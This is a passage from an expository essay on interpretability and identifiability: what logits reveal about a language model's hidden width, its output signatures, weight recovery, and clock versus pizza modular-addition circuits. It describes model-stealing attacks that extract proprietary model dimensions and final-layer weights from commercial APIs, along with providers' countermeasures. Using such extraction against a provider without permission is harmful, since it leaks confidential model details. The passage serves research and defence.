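| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The estimate was clearly wrong only for GPT-2 Small. When Carlini and colleagues examined the model's activations directly, they found only 757 distinct directions at the precision they had used. At higher precision the model does use all 768, but it barely uses the last dozen or so. The outputs had therefore revealed how many directions the model uses to a meaningful degree, which is slightly fewer than its full width.

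With OpenAI's permission, they then tested five of the company's models whose widths were secret. They inferred widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, and also inferred the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI, which had the weights, confirmed that all five were exactly right. It asked them not to publish the gpt-3.5-turbo widths, but the other three are now public because those models had been retired.

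Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently developed much the same method in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). It gave the exact widths of the small Pythia models they checked, but the result for gpt-3.5-turbo was less clear, with the singular values dropping somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They thought this estimate of the width was too high, because corrupted outputs add spurious dimensions, and about 500 of them could make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600. They settled on 4,096 because designers traditionally choose powers of two.

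That last step is weak, because GPT-2 XL, babbage-002 and two of the LLaMA models have widths that are not powers of two. The guess of 4,096 may be right, but it is based on designers' habits rather than the outputs, much as phylogenetic bracketing relies on an animal's relatives to infer an organ that left no mark. Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, since most known models of that width do. They added that the total could be much higher if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

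The outputs can also show which of two common kinds of normalisation a model uses to adjust the size of its activations just before the final layer. One kind, LayerNorm, first subtracts the activations' average, which removes one dimension. A constant added afterwards usually hides the loss, but Carlini and colleagues cancelled the constant by subtracting the average output. The singular values then fell one place earlier in models with LayerNorm, but not in models with the other kind, RMSNorm. They also fell early in ada and babbage, as expected from what is known of their design.

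All of this assumes that the numbers come straight from *Wh*. A provider could add a little random noise to the last step along extra directions. Carlini and colleagues showed that this makes GPT-2 Small, which is 768 wide, look 1,024 wide without noticeably changing its predictions. The rank alone cannot distinguish this from a model that is actually 1,024 wide, so it identifies the width only if the provider has not added such noise.

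After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the method or make it more expensive. By late 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered token probabilities, and only for a few models.

### Outputs as a signature

The same geometry can show which model produced an output. In the five-token example, C's logit is always the sum of A's and B's, so an output that breaks this rule cannot have come from that model. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) used the whole set of such rules as a signature. They compared an output from one saved stage of a small Pythia model's training with the rules for other stages and other models, and it fitted only the stage it came from.

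This lets an outsider detect some changes to a model. If the logits for a prompt change but the rules do not, the final layer is probably the same, and the provider may have altered a hidden prompt or retrained another part of the model. If the rules change too, the final layer has changed.

However, anyone who has worked out the rules can invent outputs that obey them. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) describe a signature that is harder to fake, which comes from the normalisation step. Normalisation gives *h* a fixed length, so its possible values form a sphere, or a circle when *d* = 2. The final layer stretches and rotates this sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse.

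Suppose the five-token model always scales *h* to length 1. For example, *h* = (0.6, 0.8) gives the logits 0.6, 0.8, 1.4, −0.4 and 3.4. A forger might offer 0.5, 0.8, 1.3, −0.6 and 3.1, which satisfy every addition rule in the table. But the squares of the logits for A and B should add up to 1, and the forger's add up to 0.89, so the forged logits do not lie on the ellipse.

Finlayson and colleagues tested this on outputs from Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss. They first adjusted each model's outputs to obey the other models' linear rules, so that only the ellipse distinguished them. The true source was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished the true source from a version of Olmo 2 saved just before the end of training. It works on a single output without the prompt, as long as the output includes the probabilities of all the tokens.

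Working out an unknown ellipse is far harder than working out a width. The width needs slightly more than *d* outputs. The equation of an ellipse has *d*(*d* + 3)/2 unknown numbers, so it needs at least that many outputs, which is 5 when *d* = 2 and about 8.4 million when *d* = 4,096. Fitting the ellipse is an even bigger obstacle, because the computing time grows roughly as the sixth power of *d*. Finlayson and colleagues fitted one accurately for a model of width 64, but estimated that a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years. In principle, the large model's outputs also determine its ellipse, so a quantity can be identifiable but impractical to find. The researchers also could not rule out a quicker way to forge an output without finding the ellipse.

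*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) shows that even the order of the tokens, without any probabilities, contains a good deal of this information, because a model can rank its tokens in only some of the possible orders. In the five-token model, C can never come first. Its logit is the sum of A's and B's, so it exceeds both only when both are positive, and E's logit is then higher still. Any two tokens tie along one line through the plane of possible values of *h*. The ten pairs of tokens give ten different lines, which divide the plane into 20 wedges with one order in each, so the model can produce only 20 of the 120 conceivable orders. In an example with seven tokens and a width of 3, the model could produce 352 of 5,040 orders.

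The share shrinks extremely fast as models grow, so two models are very unlikely to have a full ranking in common. After a single training step that changed each weight by at most about 0.0001, a small Pythia model could no longer produce any of the full rankings tested. A short list of top tokens is much less distinctive. Telling one version of Olmo 3 from its instruction-trained counterpart required the top 2,481 tokens of the ranking tested.

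Full rankings also reveal the approximate width, again through a drop in singular values, so hiding the probabilities does not necessarily hide *d*. This result depends on assumptions about how the activations are distributed, which real models satisfy only roughly. To forge the signature, someone would have to find a table of weights that fits a given set of rankings. Finlayson and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. They do not know how hard the problem is on average, and some cases may be easy.

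A signature identifies a model without explaining it, much as a scar pattern can identify a species of *Darwinula*.

### What the logits leave open

The logits determine *d*, but not *W* itself. Take any square table of numbers *A* that has an inverse, so that multiplying by *A* and then by its inverse changes nothing. Replace *W* by *WA* and *h* by *A*⁻¹*h*. The logits are the same as before:

(*WA*)(*A*⁻¹*h*) = *Wh*

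In the five-token model, let *A* have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The weights for token D change from (2, −2) to (2, 0), and the activations change from (1, 2) to (−1, 2). D's logit was 2 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −2 and is now 2 × (−1) + 0 × 2 = −2. The other four logits are also unchanged.

The second activation lowers D's logit in the original version but has no effect on it in the new one. So the outputs don't show whether the second activation affects token D, but they do show that the width is 2 and that C's logit is the sum of A's and B's, since both are true in every version.

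Carlini and colleagues proved that the earlier layers can supply the altered activations this requires. For any of the usual transformer designs, another set of weights has a different *W* but gives identical outputs. Normalisation fixes the length of *h*, which restricts *A* to rotations and reflections and reduces the number of undetermined values from *d*² to about half that. With *d* = 2, for instance, a rotation has one free angle. Carlini and colleagues recovered *W* for ada and babbage up to an unknown *A*, and it nearly matched the real table once they allowed for *A*. They saw no obvious way to extend the method to the layer underneath.

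Khilar (2026) argues in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that the obstacle there is mostly missing information rather than a missing technique. The evidence comes from a small invented network 64 activations wide, whose inputs vary in only eight dimensions. One of its inner tables has 2,048 weights, and 1,792 of them can change without affecting any output because no input uses them. The outputs also don't determine the number of units, because adding two units with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights has no effect, since their contributions always cancel.

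The rank method also misjudges this network, giving a width of 40, a much larger error than for GPT-2 Small. The singular values look perfectly clean, so there is no sign of the error. Khilar partly solved this by measuring the data's dimension locally. A circle is a one-dimensional curve, but it needs a two-dimensional plane to hold it. Similarly, the network's activations lie on a curved surface that has about eight dimensions but spans 40. Measuring the surface locally gives seven or eight, which shows that something nonlinear lies below the final layer but doesn't identify it.

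This is a toy example, and a real model's inputs vary along far more than eight dimensions. The general point should still hold, because no experiment on outputs can reveal a weight that never affects them.

### Recovering a whole network

For simpler kinds of network, the outputs can determine nearly everything about the network. The best-known early result for networks whose units use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, is Charles Fefferman's *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994). Fefferman proved that, under certain conditions, knowing the output for every possible input is enough to determine the number of layers, the number of units in each, and every weight, apart from two unavoidable ambiguities. The units in a layer can be listed in any order. Reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit, along with the constant it adds to its inputs, also leaves the outputs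 unchanged, because tanh of −*x* is minus tanh of *x*.

The proof, which Fefferman and Markel sketch in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, treats the input as a complex number. The output then becomes infinite at certain points. These points crowd around other points, which may themselves crowd around others, and the number of levels of crowding gives the number of layers. At each point where others crowd, they converge in separate strings, one for each unit in the corresponding layer. Nobody could recover the structure this way from a finite list of measured outputs.

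The conditions exclude some networks, such as one whose weights are all zero. Its output never changes, so the number of layers can't be inferred from it. If two units in a layer are exact copies, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output, so weights of 3 and 1 give the same outputs as 2 and 2. Fefferman and Markel also require that certain ratios of weights are not simple fractions. Networks that fail these conditions are rare if the weights are effectively random, but someone could easily build one on purpose.

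Many later networks use ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. A ReLU unit has no sign ambiguity of this kind, but it can be rescaled. Suppose the unit from the beginning, with inputs 3 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −1, has an outgoing weight of 4. We can rescale it by multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10.

| | Original unit | Rescaled unit |
|---|---|---|
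| Incoming weights | 0.5, −1 | 5, −10 |
| Outgoing weight | 4 | 0.4 |
| Activation for inputs 3 and 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Contribution to next layer | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 5 × 0.4 = 2 |
| Activation for inputs 1 and 3 | −2.5, replaced by 0 | −25, replaced by 0 |
| Contribution to next layer | 0 | 0 |

The same holds for all inputs and any positive multiplier. A negative multiplier fails because it switches the unit on when it should be off. If the unit adds a constant to its inputs, that constant must be multiplied too.

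The output of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces joined at folds, and each fold marks the inputs at which some unit switches on or off. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed that under certain assumptions the folds determine all the hidden layers, up to reordering and rescaling of the units. A unit in the first layer produces a straight fold, whose position gives the unit's weights up to scale. A unit in a later layer produces a fold that bends where it crosses the fold of an earlier unit, and the size of the bend gives the weight between the two.

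One of those assumptions, that the folds of any two connected units cross somewhere, can fail in ordinary networks. If two connected units are never active together, the weight between them can change slightly without affecting the output, so the weight cannot be identified from it. Rolnick and Körding point out that such networks are not a negligible set.

In small experiments, their method very accurately recovered the first layer of networks with two, three or four layers. It also recovered most of the second layer in two-layer networks. Some of these networks were untrained, and others had learned to recognise handwritten digits. Adding noise to the outputs would defeat the method.

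Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, found no further ambiguity that applies to all ReLU networks of a given design, provided no layer is wider than the one before. For each such design, they constructed a network whose output determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling, apart from some degenerate rivals. This does not show that every such network is identifiable. They also drew a pattern of folds with so few crossings that one could assign the folds to the first or second layer almost at will. Hou and Bergström could similarly match the same trilobite furrows to different limbs.

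A later theorem in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which any two networks with the same layer sizes and the same outputs must have the same weights, up to reordering and rescaling. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) credits Ramakrishnan with an example showing that two conditions from this line of work do not guarantee identifiability, even together.

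None of these methods comes close to recovering a whole language model. Carlini and colleagues list several reasons, including the model's size, rounded outputs, and components such as attention that the theorems don't cover. A more basic difficulty is that a language model accepts only tokens, so nobody can change its input by a tiny amount to find the exact point where a unit switches on.

### From weights to an explanation

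If someone recovered all the weights of a language model up to reordering and rescaling, those two ambiguities would hardly matter for understanding it. For example, the ReLU unit in the table is active when its first input is more than twice its second, whether its weights are 0.5 and −1 or 5 and −10. An unknown rotation of the activations would matter more, because it would change which activations seem to affect a given token.

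Even an investigator who recovered the network with no ambiguity would have only what the model's owner already has. "Active when the first input is more than twice the second" fully describes what one unit does with its inputs, but it explains the unit only when someone can say what those inputs represent and how the rest of the network uses the result. The recovered network would also give the same answers as the original on every input. Ordinary tests compare far fewer inputs, and two networks can give the same answers on those while computing them differently.

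The recovery methods did not require interpreting what the weights do. Rolnick and Körding did not need to find out how any of their handwritten-digit networks distinguished a 4 from a 9. They judged their method by the numerical difference between the true and recovered weights, which was tiny for those networks.

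## Networks that give the same answers by different internal methods

Two language models that agree on a test may still disagree on other prompts, and nobody can try every prompt. Modular addition avoids this problem because every input can be tested. Its numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 12, 8 + 6 gives 2. A modulus of 59 gives only 3,481 pairs of numbers to add, and a small network can learn to get them all right. Researchers have found networks that agree on every pair but seem to reach the answers in different ways.

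### Adding angles on a clock face

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer did modular addition. Transformers, the design behind most language models, use a component called attention to combine information from different positions in the input. This network had learned to represent numbers as points on a circle and add them by adding their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this method the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

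The number *a* becomes the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*). The angle *w* is a whole multiple of 360 degrees divided by the modulus, and that multiple is the frequency. With a modulus of 12 and a frequency of 1, *w* is 30 degrees, so neighbouring numbers are one hour apart. The network then multiplies coordinates of the two points, and standard identities turn the products into the angle of the sum:

cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))

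sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb* = sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))

For each possible answer *c*, the network compares this new point with the point for *c* by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. This gives the clock logit:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The logit reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer, and falls as *c* moves around the circle in either direction.

### Adding by finding a midpoint

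The clock method requires the network to multiply one input by another, which attention makes possible. Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers whose attention was constant, so it only added the inputs together. These networks learned modular addition well, and the numbers still formed circles, but the networks' logits did not match the clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues explain them with a method they call the pizza, which uses the midpoint between the two numbers' points. The midpoint's coordinates are

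½(cos *wa* + cos *wb*) = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)

½(sin *wa* + sin *wb*) = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)

The shared factor determines how far the midpoint is from the centre, and on which side. The other factors depend only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. Each possible answer therefore has its own pair of opposite slices, which is where the name comes from.

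The network still has to treat the two opposite slices alike. With a modulus of 12, for example, 2 + 3 and 6 + 11 both give 5, but their midpoints are at 75 and 255 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 150 degrees, which is the position of 5 on the circle. A network can double an angle approximately by using absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is never more than about 0.17 away from cos 2*t*. Absolute values are easy for ReLU units, since one unit can handle the positive inputs and another the negative ones. Applying this to the midpoint gives the pizza logit:

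|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

This is the clock logit multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the two inputs. The table shows both logits for a modulus of 12 and *w* = 30 degrees.

| Numbers added | Correct answer | Clock logit, correct answer | Clock logit, nearest wrong answers | Pizza logit, correct answer | Pizza logit, nearest wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
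| 2 and 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 0 and 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

For 2 and 3 the extra factor is cos 15°, or about 0.97, so the pizza works almost as well as the clock. For 2 and 8 it is cos 90°, which is zero. These numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is at the centre. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 3 and 9 are also at the centre, though these pairs have different sums. For all three pairs, the twelve logits are zero, so no answer scores higher than any other.

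### Why one circle is not enough

Networks deal with this weakness by using several frequencies and adding their logits. Each frequency arranges the numbers around a circle in a different order, so two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

One of the pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues analysed used frequencies of 3, 17 and 44 with a modulus of 59. For two numbers that differ by 26, the extra factor is only 0.03 for frequency 17, but 0.53 for frequency 3 and 0.34 for frequency 44, so the network can get the answer from the circles for those two frequencies.

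Adding more frequencies does not fully solve the problem for a modulus of 12. At odd frequencies, 2 and 8 are still exactly opposite. At even frequencies they share a point, but 4 and 10 also share one, so these frequencies don't determine whether 4 or 10 is the answer. A modulus of 59 avoids this because 59 is odd, and an odd number of points evenly spaced around a circle has no exactly opposite pairs.

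The clock has no blind spots of this kind, but it also benefits from using several frequencies. With a modulus of 59 and a single frequency of 1, the correct answer has a logit of 1 and its neighbours have logits of 0.994, so a tiny error could change the result. With frequencies of 3, 17 and 44, the correct answer would have a logit of 3, and the highest logit for a wrong answer would be about 1.94.

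Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles in each network. With one circle, the pizza network answered 32.8 per cent of the questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs. With three circles, the pizza network reached 91.4 per cent and the clock network reached 100 per cent.

The pizza network also contained three companion circles, each with double the frequency of one of the main circles. Because of this doubling, numbers that are nearly opposite on a main circle end up close together on its companion, so the companions work best where the main circles are weakest. With all six circles, the network got every answer right. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the companions formed early in training to compensate for this weakness, then mostly faded as training shrank unneeded weights. They are still visible in the embeddings,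 the lists of numbers that represent the inputs, but contribute little to the outputs.

### Telling the methods apart from outside

Trained clock and pizza networks both get every question right, so their answers don't show which method a network uses. Their logits can be used to tell them apart, because a pizza network's logits are larger for some pairs of inputs than for others, in a pattern that the clock formula does not predict. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each circle of the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the logits and the clock formula about 75 per cent. The clock formula explained that much because the two formulas share a term.

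A customer could tell these networks apart by their probabilities, but not by their chosen answers alone. The probabilities don't reveal a constant added to every logit, but this doesn't matter because the logits for all possible answers average zero under either formula.

Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two measures. One of them, distance irrelevance, uses only the logits of correct answers. It compares their variation among input pairs with the same difference to their overall variation. A low value means the difference between the inputs largely determines the logit, as in the pizza algorithm. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85.

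Gradient symmetricity requires access to the embeddings. It measures whether nudging the embedding of *a* changes a logit in the same way as nudging the embedding of *b*. The two effects should match in a pizza network, since only the sum of the embeddings matters. In a clock network, the effect of changing *a* depends on *b*, because the network multiplies them. The pizza network scored 0.99 and the clock network 0.33. When the measures conflict, Zhong and colleagues use distance irrelevance to identify a pizza and symmetrical gradients to rule out a clock.

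The clock formula did not fit perfectly either. With one circle isolated, the clock network's logits varied with the sum of the inputs, which the formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to errors in the network's last step.

### How the design affects the method

Zhong and colleagues studied what makes a network learn one method or the other by training many transformers with different widths and attention rates. The attention rate, which they introduced, runs from 0, where attention is constant, to 1, where it is ordinary. Networks usually learned pizzas at low rates and clocks at high rates, with a fairly sharp change between them. The change came at a higher rate in wider networks, perhaps because widening a network strengthens its other layers more than its attention. Some networks near the boundary may have used both methods, with some circles working as clocks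 and others as pizzas.

Anyone who knows a network's width and attention rate can make a good guess about its method, but only if its embeddings form circles. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that formed clear circles, and among networks with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. In others the embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these for later study. A test designed to separate clocks from pizzas could easily mislabel a network that uses neither method.

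### Whether the clock and the pizza are really one method

These networks' methods may differ less than they seem to. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention all carry out the same general procedure. They compare it to a standard graph search algorithm, which programmers can implement with different data structures.

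The procedure resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For instance, several positive whole numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the correct answer is the one in every group.

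The modulus 59 is prime, so numbers can't be grouped exactly by their remainders after division by a smaller factor. McCracken and colleagues therefore use approximate groups of numbers that are close together on a frequency's circle. With frequency 17, neighbours on the circle differ by 7, so a unit might be active for answers of 10, 17, 24, 31 and 38.

This account makes a testable prediction. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network picks its frequencies at random, the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, there is at least an even chance that the correct answer beats every other by a margin of 0.4 with four frequencies and a modulus of 59, or by 0.8 with eight frequencies and a modulus of 5,900. In trained clocks, pizzas and simpler networks, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve.

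McCracken and colleagues also replaced the activations of individual units with simple waves. In networks with one to four layers, this usually left the accuracy unchanged, although the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. A one-layer network with no learned embeddings uses every possible frequency, but adding learned embeddings or another layer reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues do not know why, and say the two kinds of network may have learned something significantly different that everyone has missed.

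The difference between clocks and pizzas still matters, even though there is good evidence that they share a procedure. Both kinds of network combine evidence from several frequencies, but they differ in whether they are less sure about numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock does not arise naturally. They downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to the units just after attention. If the network had already added the angles, as a clock does, these inputs would form a ring. In both networks they formed a filled disc, as midpoints do, and two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation.

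They also explain why this happens. Most units in this layer receive an input of the form cos(*wa* + *φ*) + cos(*wb* + *ψ*), with fixed shifts *φ* and *ψ*. If the two shifts are equal within each unit, all the inputs are mixtures of the midpoint's two coordinates. If the shifts are unrelated, describing the inputs takes four numbers, and the network keeps *a* and *b* separate. Across hundreds of trained networks, the shifts were nearly equal with both constant and ordinary attention. They were clearly unequal only in networks that received *a* and *b* in separate slots.

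The conclusion that clocks and pizzas are nearly the same is only partly convincing. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the measures used by Zhong and colleagues and found that neither always separates the two designs. But their results also show a large gap in gradient symmetricity between networks with constant and ordinary attention: 0.78, compared with 0.21 for distance irrelevance on the same scale. They also found that attention does a little multiplication, which affects a few units. The networks may therefore differ in degree, with attention contributing much less than the clock account supposed. The logit patterns would then still be evidence of a difference, but it would be wrong to infer from them that a network contains a clock. The two papers that argue for a single method come from largely the same group, so neither is an independent check on the other.

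*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that three idealised networks, built from smooth waves, square waves or a combination of the two, can also solve the problem, almost surely reaching perfect accuracy as their hidden layer becomes infinitely wide. The proof gives different formulas for how clearly the correct answer stands out, so here too the logits could distinguish networks that give the same answers.

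### Two networks that draw the same skull

The different networks for modular addition still share circles and frequencies. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that differ far more. Each network generates a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returning a colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every pixel.

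One of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users chose one or more favourites from 15 images at a time, and the software made slightly altered copies of the networks behind them. Users could continue from one another's pictures and didn't have to aim for a particular result. One line of descent produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote its network in a standard layered form without changing the computation. They then gave the same layered design random weights and trained it to copy the skull using gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. After 100,000 steps, the two networks' pictures looked identical.

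Every unit has an activation for each pixel, so its activations also form a picture. In the evolved network most of these pictures are tidy and symmetrical, and some correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. Only 24 of them are distinct, and the rest are copies that carry information from layer to layer. In the trained network the pictures are irregular patchworks, and symmetry does not appear until the final output.

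Kumar and colleagues call the tidy organisation a unified factored representation, because it stores each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the untidy one a fractured entangled representation. They found the same contrast in networks that drew a butterfly and an apple.

### What changing a weight reveals

A network's output may not show whether one mechanism produces both sides of a symmetrical picture, but changing a weight can. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, illustrate this with the function *y* = |*x*|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. Suppose one network multiplies both arms of the V by a shared weight of 1, while another has a separate weight of 1 for each arm. Both networks output 2 when *x* is 2 or −2. Raising the shared weight to 1.5 changes both answers to 3, while raising one of the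 separate weights to 1.5 changes only one.

Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time in the evolved and trained networks that generate the skull. In the evolved network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorts the whole skull and breaks its symmetry. For the apple, changing one weight in the evolved network swings the stem from side to side, while changes to the trained network often affect the stem, body and colour together.

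They chose which examples to show in the paper, but tried to be fair to both networks and published the rest. They also considered whether the trained network might look tidy if its activations were rotated, which need not affect its outputs. To check, they looked for a more natural set of directions in each layer, and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained skull still looked disorganised, while the evolved one still varied in sensible ways. Networks built only from the more usual ReLU units were also disorganised.

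The experiment clearly shows that networks with the same design and nearly the same outputs can be organised very differently, but it is much weaker evidence about why. The evolved network had a long history in which people kept choosing pictures that seemed promising, and symmetry appeared well before the skull. The trained network had one fixed target, a picture the evolved network had produced, so the evolved network's structure may have suited that picture unusually well. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that gradient descent always causes fracture.

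In *Are UFOs Real?* (November 2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues trained networks to draw a butterfly while a second network compressed their activations. They penalised activations that the second network could not reconstruct. The resulting butterfly was nearly identical to one from ordinary training, but the activations were much more regular. Gradient descent can therefore produce tidier networks, although this regularity is not very surprising because the training rewarded compressibility.

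The same method had a larger effect on modular division. Small transformers often memorise their training examples long before they suddenly learn to answer new ones, a pattern researchers call grokking. In one ordinary run with a modulus of 97, the network mastered the training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to answer new ones. Networks trained with the added pressure typically needed about a twelfth as many steps as ordinary ones to answer new examples. So the pressure affects learning as well as the appearance of the activations.

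Lehman and Stanley asked whether the hidden difference matters when a network goes on learning. They repeatedly trained networks on only part of a picture or function, first towards a variation and then back towards the original, and then checked the part left out of this training. The training damaged that part much less in the tidier networks, as long as the variation suited their organisation and was not too large. Copying the tidy organisation into new networks also reduced the damage, which makes it more likely that organisation was the cause.

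Two networks that agree now may respond differently to the same further training, which gives an outsider another kind of evidence. A customer who can retrain a model but can't see its weights could in principle compare models this way. However, the three papers on fractured networks share authors, and the case for tidiness rests partly on judging pictures by eye.

### Whether large models are fractured or alike

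A skull has one obvious symmetry, while a language model has to learn an enormous number of regularities from many examples of each. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might eventually learn that skulls are symmetrical, but they still suspect that large models are fractured. One of their examples comes from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. It correctly answered 9 in all three trials when asked to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but answered 10 every time when asked to add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese.

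Three trials of one wording suggest that GPT-3 did not handle the two sums in exactly the same way, but they are weak evidence of separate adding mechanisms. A single mechanism could give both results if the model passed it the wrong numbers for the animals. GPT-4 got such questions right, but it may have used either one shared mechanism or several that all worked.

Other researchers expect large models to become more alike inside. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that separately trained models come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. This hypothesis is closely related to the older idea of universality, that networks learning similar tasks arrive at similar internal solutions. Barez and colleagues treat both as core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability. Kumar and colleagues see Huh's work as part of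 an optimism about scale, which they question using their skull example.

The two views are more compatible than they seem, because they concern different things. Researchers often compare models by checking whether they represent the same items as similar. Suppose one model represents a cat, a dog and a car as (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 1), and another represents them as (0, 1), (−0.1, 0.9) and (−1, 0). No item has the same activations in both models, but the distances between items are identical because one set is a rotation of the other. A measure based on distances would therefore score the two models as identical.

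Even perfect agreement on such a measure would not show that the models use the information in the same way. The clock and pizza networks both represent numbers as circles, so comparing their embeddings could make them look alike. Any difference between them arises later, when they combine the two numbers. Similarly, two large models could agree that cats are more like dogs than like cars but use different circuits to answer a question about them.

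### What one network reveals about another

Two networks trained from different random weights have no common ancestor, unlike the animals in a phylogenetic bracket. Any internal similarity between them must come from something else they share, such as a task, design or training method. A model made by retraining an existing one is more like a descendant, because it starts with the old model's weights.

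For separately trained networks, the choice of relatives to compare matters a great deal. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, two networks with similar widths and attention rates probably used the same method, unless they were close to the boundary between methods. For the skull networks, a shared design was not enough to infer a shared internal organisation. Someone who had studied only the conventionally trained skull and butterfly would probably have predicted the trained apple's disorganised interior correctly, but would have been badly wrong about the evolved apple.

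Related networks are more useful when an investigator also has evidence from the network in question. The investigator could examine the internals of many small networks, learn which logit patterns go with which methods, and then look for those patterns in a network whose internals remain unexamined. Stevens recommended this procedure for fossils, and it has the same weakness here, because it can identify only methods that the examined networks used.

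Small networks can also be a misleading guide to large ones. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. They found that the model uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Someone who had studied modular addition in small networks might instead expect the model to use a circle of twelve to work out which month comes six months after August. For addition at least, the model has the kind of shared mechanism that Kumar and colleagues feared large models might lack.

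## Networks whose every weight is known but whose explanation is not settled

Researchers can read every weight in clock and pizza networks, so the internal arrangement *h* is fully known. They still disagree about how to describe what it does, and whether the two kinds of network really add in different ways. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability can settle such disputes. They trained networks small enough for a computer to list thousands of candidate explanations and check each one.

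### Two ways to look for an explanation

The networks had two inputs and two hidden layers of two to five units each. They learned to compute logic gates, which take inputs of 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1. AND returns 1 only when both inputs are 1, OR only when at least one is, and XOR only when exactly one is. Explaining a network that computes XOR means identifying which simpler gates it combines and which units compute them.

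One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues removed units and connections from a network and ran what remained on its own. A circuit passed if it gave the right answer on all the test data. They then tried to assign a logic gate to every unit in the circuit. An interpretation passed if each unit's activations split cleanly into two groups, one representing 0 and the other 1, and if the gates fitted together from layer to layer.

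The other strategy is to choose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Suppose the algorithm computes A OR B, computes A NAND B (which is 1 unless both inputs are 1), and returns 1 if both results are 1. For inputs of 1 and 1, OR gives 1 and NAND gives 0, so the answer is 0. For inputs of 0 and 0, NAND gives 1. Copying that 1 into the first calculation changes its answer from 0 to 1. If a group of units in the network carries the NAND result, copying its activations from the second run into the first should also change the network's answer to 1. This swap is called an interchange intervention. A mapping from algorithm to units passed if the network and the algorithm agreed after every such swap.

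### How one unit can be two gates

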